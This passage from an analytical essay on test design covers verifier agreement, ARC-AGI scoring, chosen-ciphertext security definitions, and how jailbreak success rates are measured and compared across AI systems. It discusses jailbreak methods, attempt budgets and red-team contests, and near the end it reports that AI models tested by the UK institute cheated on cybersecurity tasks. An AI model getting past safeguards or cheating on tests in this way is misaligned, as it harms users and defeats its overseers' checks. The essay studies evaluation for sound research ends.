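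The researchers tested the verifier by having another contestant, Gemini 3.1 Pro, repeat the same work on 414 problems. The two models agreed on whether to exclude a problem in 97.5% of cases. When both kept a problem, they chose the same answer 99.4% of the time. They differed on only two answers, and the researchers checked these by hand and found that each model had made one mistake. When each model made three attempts and took its majority answer, both got both problems right.

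The 97.5% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because exclusions were so rare. The models disagreed on about ten problems, and the original verifier had excluded only 11 of the full 570. If each model had excluded 11 of the 414, ten disagreements would mean they shared only six exclusions. Two verifiers that each picked 11 of the 414 at random would still agree on about 95% of the problems.

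Xu and colleagues conclude that changing the verifier would leave the rankings essentially unchanged. That is plausible for the solvers, since ten problems are less than 2% of the total. But each author has only 30 problems, so losing one or two of its hardest could noticeably lower its rating. The comparison also can't detect mistakes that both verifiers make. To find those, human experts would need to check a random sample of problems, including ones that both verifiers accepted.

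### When a control must solve the item

An evaluator can require that a control, rather than the challenger, solve the item. ARC-AGI, a series of tests built around unfamiliar puzzles, uses people as the control. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation that runs the tests, describes the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. During a preview, more than 1,200 people completed over 3,900 games, most of them successfully, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). This makes it hard to excuse a system's failure by saying that the games are impossible.

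The scoring also depends on people. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system's score on a level is the square of its efficiency compared with a human baseline, capped at 115%. If the baseline is 20 actions and the system takes 40, it scores (20/40)², or 25%. The baseline requires a human action count for each level, so someone must have finished it.

Such a rule is useful for finding things that people can do and systems can't. It is a poor way to decide which is better. Suppose a system and a control each answer 1,000 items:

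| | Control passes | Control fails |
|---|---|---|
| System passes | 850 | 80 |
| System fails | 50 | 20 |

The system passes 930 items (93%) and the control passes 900 (90%). If the evaluator counts only the 900 items that the control solved, the control scores 100% by construction, while the system passes 850 of them, or 94.4%. The system's score has gone up, but it has fallen behind the control because the rule removed all 80 items that only the system solved. Keeping only the items that the system solved would instead give the system 100% and the control 91.4%.

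A fairer rule would keep any item that the system or the control solved. That removes only the 20 items that both failed, so the system scores 94.9% and the control 91.8%. The system still leads by about the same margin. But the evaluator would still need to inspect items that only one of them passed, because a wrong answer can match an error in the answer key.

Whether an item counts as solvable by a person also depends on how many people try it. If each person has a 20% chance of solving an item, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The item will probably qualify as solvable by humans even though a typical person fails it four times out of five. An evaluator who wants a score for ordinary people therefore needs one group to determine which items qualify and a separate, randomly chosen group to take the test.

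A test limited to what people can do also has a ceiling. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. According to EconoTimes (2026), it scored 99.9% with a different harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 100% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, also with a special setup. These scores show that the models can now handle games that people can finish, but they don't show how the models would do on games that people can't.

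### The forbidden question in cryptography

Cryptographers use a similar kind of rule to decide whether an encryption scheme is secure. Encryption turns a message into a *ciphertext*, a scrambled version that outsiders shouldn't be able to read. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but decrypting it requires a private key. The standard test is an imaginary game against an attacker:

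1. The attacker receives the public key and may ask for the decryption of any ciphertexts they like.
2. The attacker writes two messages of equal length.
3. A coin toss decides which of the two to encrypt. The attacker receives the result, called the *challenge ciphertext*.
4. The attacker may ask for more decryptions, but not of the challenge ciphertext.
5. The attacker guesses which message it contains.

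A scheme is secure against *chosen-ciphertext attacks* if no attacker with realistic computing power can win noticeably more than half the time. This is a worst-case claim, so one successful attack refutes it, even a contrived one.

It is reasonable to let the attacker ask for decryptions, because real systems sometimes reveal them by accident. RWTH Aachen's *IND-CCA security*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a mail server that receives encrypted messages containing a recipient's name followed by the text. If the server doesn't recognize the name, it replies with an error that repeats it. With some encryption schemes, an attacker who intercepts a message can swap the name and the text without being able to read either. The server then treats the secret text as a name and sends it back in the error.

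The attacker must not be able to request the decryption of the challenge ciphertext itself, though. Otherwise they could read the message and win against every scheme, however good. LibreTexts' *Defining CCA Security* calls the result "a security definition that can never be satisfied". The evaluator would learn nothing, because every system would fail.

The standard rule forbids the attacker from requesting the decryption of only one ciphertext, the challenge itself. The attacker may still alter the challenge slightly and request the decryption of the altered version, which is how the attack on the mail server works. A broader prohibition would let schemes that are vulnerable to this attack pass. *Detecting Dangerous Queries* defines a security notion for systems that may fail the standard test but whose dangerous requests, the ones that would help the attacker, can be recognised by a program.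 The paper gives this notion its own name to distinguish it from the full guarantee.

### How the wording changes the result

In *Subtleties in the Definition of IND-CCA*, Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz (2015) found that researchers had written the rule against decrypting the challenge in different ways and assumed that this made no difference. They studied four versions, which differ in two ways. The rule can apply only after the attacker receives the challenge, or to earlier requests as well. An attacker who breaks the rule can lose the game (a "penalty"), or the definition can consider only attackers who never break it (an "exclusion"). They proved that the four versions are not all equivalent for public-key encryption.

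An invented encryption scheme shows how the timing can matter. Each user has a secret password. The scheme always encrypts that password as 0 but encrypts every other message securely. Nobody can work out the password from the public key, but the encryption program can check whether a message is the password.

Before receiving the challenge, an attacker asks for the decryption of 0 and learns the password. They then submit the password and some other message as their two choices. The challenge is 0 exactly when it contains the password, so the attacker wins every time.

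If the prohibition starts only after the attacker receives the challenge, this attack is allowed and the scheme fails. If the prohibition also covers earlier requests and breaking it means losing, the attacker loses whenever the challenge is 0 and wins only the other half of the games. That is no better than guessing, so the scheme passes.

Under either rule, someone with brief access to the decryption machine could learn the password and then recognise it whenever anybody sent it. Under the broader prohibition, this weakness does not count against the system, because the attacker had asked about the ciphertext before it became the challenge.

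The choice between a penalty and an exclusion matters because an attacker can't always predict the challenge, and in rare cases one of their earlier requests might happen to match it. A penalty makes the attacker lose only those games, while an exclusion may disqualify the whole method of attack, even if it nearly always works.

Bellare and colleagues also proved that the four versions are equivalent for *key encapsulation*, a form of encryption that sends randomly generated keys. The attacker doesn't choose the messages in that case, so the password trick wouldn't work. A difference in wording can therefore matter for one kind of system but not another.

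The timing of permitted requests matters too. In *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Phan and Pointcheval (2004) showed that no number of requests after the challenge can replace one made before it, or vice versa. In the example, learning the password after the challenge is too late because the attacker must submit the two messages before it. An evaluator who limits a tester to 20 questions should also state when the tester may ask them.

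### Conditions to set before the test

Evaluators need to decide which failures will count before anyone sees the results, because almost any failure can look excusable afterwards. Suppose a system fails 50 of 1,000 items. The control also failed 20 of them, reviewers disagree about the wording of another 15, and the challenger can't prove the answer to 10 more, which leaves five failures with no excuse. The system scores 95% if every item counts, but an evaluator who favors the system can drop the other 45 failures and report 950 out of 955, or 99.5%.

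A written protocol should settle at least the following:

- whether the challenger must only supply a correct answer or must also be able to find it again without notes
- who decides whether an item is valid, and whether that judge is also a contestant
- whether the challenger loses anything for submitting an invalid item
- which people or systems can qualify an item as solvable, and how many attempts they get
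- exactly which items or requests are off limits, and from what point in the test

Evaluators should also apply the conditions to successes. Suppose a system passes 900 of 1,000 items, and a fifth of the passed items and a fifth of the failed items are unfair. If reviewers check only the failures, they remove 20 failures and the score rises from 90% to 91.8%. If they check everything, they also remove 180 successes and the score stays at 90%.

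A condition for counting failures can be reasonable for one purpose and too lax for another. Requiring the challenger to know the answer makes sense in a duel, but under that rule a chatbot could give two contradictory doses for the same patient without it counting as a failure. Someone can show that at least one dose is wrong without knowing the right one. An evaluator comparing two systems for reading scans can drop tumours that both missed without changing which ranks higher, but a hospital deciding whether either system is safe must count those tumours, even if its own doctors would have missed them too.

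Lax test conditions have mattered in practice. In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher described an attack on SSL, which then protected much of the web's traffic. An attacker could recover the secret inside an intercepted ciphertext by sending a server many altered copies of it and watching how the server responded. A security test that gave attackers no information about decryptions would not have counted this as a failure.

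Evaluators can reduce the damage from a badly chosen condition by publishing each excused failure and the reason for excusing it. In the example with 50 failures, they would report 950 passes, five undisputed failures and 45 excused ones, so a reader who rejects an excuse could count those items as failures.

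## How can systems be compared when the challenger adapts to each?

Even if evaluators agree in advance which failures will count, they may be unable to compare two systems, because each may face a different test. This is hard to avoid in red teaming, where testers reword a request after a refusal. Two systems reply differently, so testers soon ask them different things. Evaluators still use attack success rates to rank systems by safety, or to rank *jailbreaks*, ways of getting past a system's safeguards.

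### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare these rankings with drug trials. If 65% of patients survive for three years on a new drug and 40% on the old one, doctors want to use those figures to predict how future patients will do. Comparing the two estimates makes sense only if they estimate the same kind of thing. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would be a mistake, however many patients took part.

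An attack success rate estimates the probability that a request from the distribution 𝒟 leads to a response that violates the standard *s*, when the tester works under the conditions 𝒞. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities, which they call *conceptual coherence*, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its own probability. Collecting more data doesn't help meet either requirement.

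The choice of requests alone can make a rate invalid. One large study used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' rules, and the models complied with between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, they found many harmless ones, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answered all ten would look unsafe partly because it answered requests that the policy allows.

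### One try or 392

In a 2023 paper, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method. The 31% is based on one response to each request, while the 89% is based on 392, from which a program picked the most promising one for the judge. The 89% is therefore close to the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds, whereas the 31% is the chance that a single try does.

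For independent tries that each succeed with probability *p*, the earlier calculation for 100 tries becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* for *K* tries:

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The formula applies to each request separately, so an evaluator can't use it to convert a system's average rate to a different number of tries. Suppose system X complies with each harmful request 1% of the time, while system Y always complies with one request in 100 and never with the rest. Both have a one-try rate of 1%. After 392 tries at each request, X's rate is 98% and Y's is still 1%. Readers need the results for each request to predict the effect of allowing more tries.

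Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder case of this in two Llama 2 models. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under almost all of the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the replies became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it slightly above zero for others. That slight increase has little effect on the single-try rate but makes at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

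They also repeated the 160 requests from the large study 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best jailbreak in that study had scored about 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who reports success over many tries should show that their method beats repeating the plain request.

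More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as harmful, independently each time, a system that never misbehaves will appear to fail on about 63% of requests when each request gets 100 tries.

### Equal attempt budgets

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods under the same limit of 100 calls to the target system per request. Every response from the target counted as one call, including refusals and responses from practice runs. The paper's measure, ASR@*B*, is the share of requests on which a method succeeds within *B* calls. The tests used 200 harmful requests and five target models.

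The ranking of the methods depended on how many calls they were allowed. On the smallest Llama model, a method called TAP beat one called BoN by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but BoN led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. TAP's early lead is well beyond what chance would explain. BoN's later lead is less certain because, with 200 requests, it is slightly less than two standard errors if we treat the scores as separate samples.

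Complicated methods often did worse than simple ones. Two methods that only work through a fixed list of five or eight variants averaged 88.5% and 90.7% over the five models. Of the seven methods that use a second AI model to devise their attempts, six averaged between 28% and 70%, even with up to 100 calls. The seventh had the highest average of any method, 98.7%, and needed fewer than four calls per request, but it first made many calls to its own AI model, which the shared budget doesn't include. He and colleagues track these calls separately, and acknowledge that counting calls to the target also ignores the length of the responses, the price and the human work of writing the variants. Their protocol doesn't yet cover conversations with several turns.

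Their results also show how much a comparison between systems can depend on the attack method. GPT-4o's attack success rate was 63.5 points lower than the smallest Llama model's with one method and 11.5 points higher with another. GPT-4o looks clearly safer when the rates are averaged over all 11 methods (65% for GPT-4o and 82% for the Llama model), but an attacker who knew to use the most successful method would have found almost no difference (98.5% and 99.0%).

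*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that reproduces published methods, does not give every method the same budget. It keeps the settings from each original paper because a single budget might force a method to work in a way its inventors didn't intend, and it reports how much text each method uses alongside its success rate. This is a reasonable way to check whether a published result holds up, but the headline rates come from unequal budgets. A curve of success against the number of calls avoids choosing a single budget, and readers can look up the success rate at the number of calls a real attacker could make.

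### Giving every tester every system

If different people test each system, equal budgets aren't enough for a fair comparison. In a *crossed design*, every tester examines every system, in random order and with the same budget.

Suppose testers' success rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points because of skill. Chance, and how well a tester's approach suits a particular system, add another 5 points. If ten people test system A and ten others test system B, the standard error of the difference is

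√(2 × (10² + 5²) / 10) = 5 points.

If the same ten people test both systems, the differences in general skill cancel out and the standard error falls to √(2 × 5² / 10), or 2.2 points. This crossed design needs half as many people as using separate groups for the same number of sessions, and it can detect a 5-point difference that using separate groups would probably miss.

The order in which testers face the systems matters because testers learn. If everyone tests A first and B second, B faces more experienced testers. Giving half the testers each order removes this bias as long as experience with A helps against B as much as experience with B helps against A. If testers learn tricks on a weak system that also work on a strong one, but learn nothing from the strong one, the strong system will still look somewhat worse than it is. The evaluator can check for this by comparing only each tester's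 first session.

The evaluator must also decide what to hold equal across systems. A tester who has two hours with each system gets fewer tries at the slower one. An equal number of tries fixes this, but it unfairly favors a system that needs long conversations before it fails.

Public contests can use one large pool of testers for many systems. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on one that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Participants didn't know which models they were testing, which made it harder for them to favour a developer. Among the 24 ranked models, testers succeeded in between 0.3% of attempts (GPT-6.1 Terra) and 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL).

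A contest is a crossed design only if every participant makes the same effort against every model. Suppose beginners succeed in 1% of attempts and experts in 10%, on two equally secure models. If beginners make 90% of the attempts on one model and 50% on the other, the measured rates will be 1.9% and 5.5%. Participants in the November contest had very unequal success. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, more than 1,200 each on average, but only 1,179 participants broke any model. Many of the others probably made only a few attempts, but skill must have mattered too.

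### Fixed items or equal effort?

An evaluator can test every system with the same fixed list of attacks, or give testers the same time and resources to adapt to each system. A fixed list is inexpensive to run and easy to repeat, but it can bias the comparison. If testers spent months refining the list against one system, that system will do worse on it than an equally secure rival, just as the models used as adversaries did worse on the reading and inference tests. If a developer has already trained its system to resist the listed attacks, the system will do better than it would against new ones. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to keep them out of training data.

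In July 2026, the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI compared four companies' models using a fixed list of attacks. It generated 1,000 attacks by combining known elements at random and another 500 with an expert's guidance, according to its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It called an attack *universal* if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity, and then estimated the cost of finding a universal attack by random search.

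*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives estimated costs of $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if one existed, would cost more than $14,000. Hundreds of successful attacks on the first two models and none on the other two are strong evidence that the pairs really differ on this list.

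The size of the difference is much less certain. The $14,000 is a statistical minimum that depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. If it had tried ten times as many and still found nothing, the minimum would have been roughly ten times higher, with no change in either model. Also, if usage charges make up most of the cost, a model that costs five times as much to use will seem five times as hard to break, even if the same share of attacks works. The cutoff for universal attacks also leaves out some weaknesses, because an attack that works on 70% of requests doesn't count.

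The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains that FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Expert guidance increased the number of universal attacks tenfold for some models, so a skilled attacker who could also adapt might find weaknesses that the fixed list missed, which could widen or narrow the gap between the models.

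Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. This is a fair criticism of any simple count, since a jailbreak that produces textbook facts is less dangerous than one that produces a working plan. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, later proposed grading jailbreaks by the capabilities they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These grades would help only if the same people, or people with no stake in the result, assigned them for every developer.

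The UK AI Security Institute has measured how long its testers take to break each system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, Davies (2025) says that the testers eventually broke every system they tried. A pass-or-fail test would therefore have given every system the same result, but the time needed varied widely. For some models it rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. If the testers also became more skilled in that period, the increase in time understates how much the safeguards improved. The times depend on the testers' skill, so a second team would need to test some of the same systems before anyone could compare its times with the first team's.

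An evaluator can also adapt the items to each system and still put the scores on one scale. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the kind of statistical model behind AdvScore to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several benchmarks, about ten items were enough to estimate a language model's full score if a program chose each item based on that model's earlier answers. The program chooses each item before seeing the system's answer to it, whereas a hostile challenger keeps an item because the system failed it. The score also accounts for each item's difficulty. The method relies on items having the same relative difficulty for a new system as for the earlier ones.

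The researchers also found that three separate factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are and how they handle harm that depends on context. A single safety ranking therefore depends on how much weight the evaluator gives each factor.

### Items on which two systems disagree

Two systems may give the same answer to nearly every ordinary test item, so a random sample provides little evidence about which is better. An evaluator can make the comparison more sensitive, without favouring either system, by choosing items on which they disagree.

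Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, used this method on nine language models. They showed people two sentences and asked which one they would be more likely to encounter. With random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models nearly always preferred the same sentence, and they did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices.

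They then searched for *controversial* pairs, in which one model rated only the first sentence as likely and another rated only the second as likely. For example, GPT-2 rated "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" as more likely than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", while a model called ELECTRA did the reverse. All ten people who saw this pair chose the sentence about rust. Over all the controversial pairs, though, GPT-2 and RoBERTa predicted people's choices best, and a simple model that counts two-word sequences did worst.

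This selection is fair to both models because it doesn't use the human answers. On each pair, exactly one of the two models will agree with a given person, and it could be either. In the earlier example, where a system and a control took the same 200 items, this method would keep the 42 that only one of them passed. The control would score 71% on those items and the system 29%. This gap is larger than the nine-point difference over the full set but has the same direction. The evaluator can recover the original gap by multiplying the new one by 42/200.

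Disagreement among people also limits how well any model can predict their choices. Golan and colleagues estimated this limit by calculating how accurately they could predict each person's choices from everyone else's. Six of the nine models fell significantly short of it on the controversial pairs, a weakness that the random pairs had not revealed.

The researchers got even larger differences by changing words in real sentences until two models disagreed. The weakest models then did worse than chance. Some of the altered sentences were very unnatural, though, so these results are weaker evidence about ordinary language. In another test, the researchers altered sentences without lowering the probability each model assigned to them. People usually preferred the original, and every model scored below chance. The researchers used the same search procedure for all nine models, so they tried equally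 hard to expose each one.

In safety testing, an evaluator could send the same requests to two chatbots and have experts judge only the cases where one refused and the other complied. This would save a lot of expert time, but the experts would not see any request that both answered harmfully. The evaluator could still tell which chatbot was safer, but not whether either was safe enough to use.

### When sharing a judge isn't enough

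Using the same judge for every system doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may be better at recognising harm in one system's responses than in another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally unsafe and the judge is equally accurate overall:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeed | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes that the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
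| Real failures that the judge marks as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

If *α* is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of real failures that it wrongly marks as successes, then on average

reported rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

For A, this gives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 46%. With 500 responses from each system, the false gap of 14 points would be about 4.5 standard errors, which is highly significant by an ordinary test.

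The evaluator can solve the equation for the true rate:

*α* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The formula gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% for A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% for B. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to use an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

The correction works only with separate error rates for each system. If the evaluator averages them and uses a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23% for both, the corrected rates become 38% for A and 62% for B, and the false gap grows from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. It also warns that the correction is unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula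 then divides by a small number.

Finding the error rates takes human work. If experts mark 100 real successes and 100 real failures for each system, the corrected gap will be right on average, but its 95% margin of error will be about ±16 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the experts' work between successes and failures to minimize this margin.

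The formula doesn't help when a judge finds no harmful responses. If the judge also never raises a false alarm, the formula estimates a rate of zero whether the judge recognises all harmful responses or only a fifth of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges in a customer transaction system, concludes that a judge's report of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human evidence.

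Real judges have disagreed enough to reverse a ranking. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, a simple rule-based judge put the success rate of a jailbreak at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge that used ChatGPT put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. At least one of the judges must have been badly wrong about Haiku, and running more attacks would not have shown which one.

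### Comparing models from several developers

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index of 56 models. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to refusals. Without the second share, a model that refused everything would come first. If refusals had two-thirds of the weight, such a model would score 67%, while one that handled 90% of each kind correctly would score 90%.

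Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include filters that block harmful requests or responses. It runs open models itself, without such filters. An attacker who downloads an open model can also leave the filters out, so the comparison is reasonable for someone worried about determined attackers. It is less useful to a company choosing between two hosted services that both use filters, and it doesn't show which developer trained its model better.

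The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. Its industry partners, including NVIDIA and Microsoft, which make AI models themselves, helped identify those harms. Leaving out contested subjects such as political bias makes judging easier and probably more consistent, but a model can do well on the index and still have serious problems in those areas.

Companies may be more willing to take part if nobody publishes their names. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tested 39 systems for an early version of its jailbreak benchmark and didn't name them. None of the systems did better against jailbreaks than on the ordinary safety test. Readers can see that the problem was widespread, but they can't use the results to choose a system or check whether a developer has fixed its weaknesses.

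*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute checked five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. One clear case per model is enough to establish this, but ranking the models requires cheating rates from the same tasks. Gray Swan measures how often models cheat in 25 scenarios, and its results for November releases range from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

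Anyone can test a released model, but a government institute needs the developer's cooperation to test one before release. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might not give the UK's institute access to new models. Anthropic had by then declined to submit a model twice in a month. Developers who can choose which models to submit can leave out those they expect to do badly. But they may also refuse for other reasons, so readers can't infer from a missing result how the model would have ranked.
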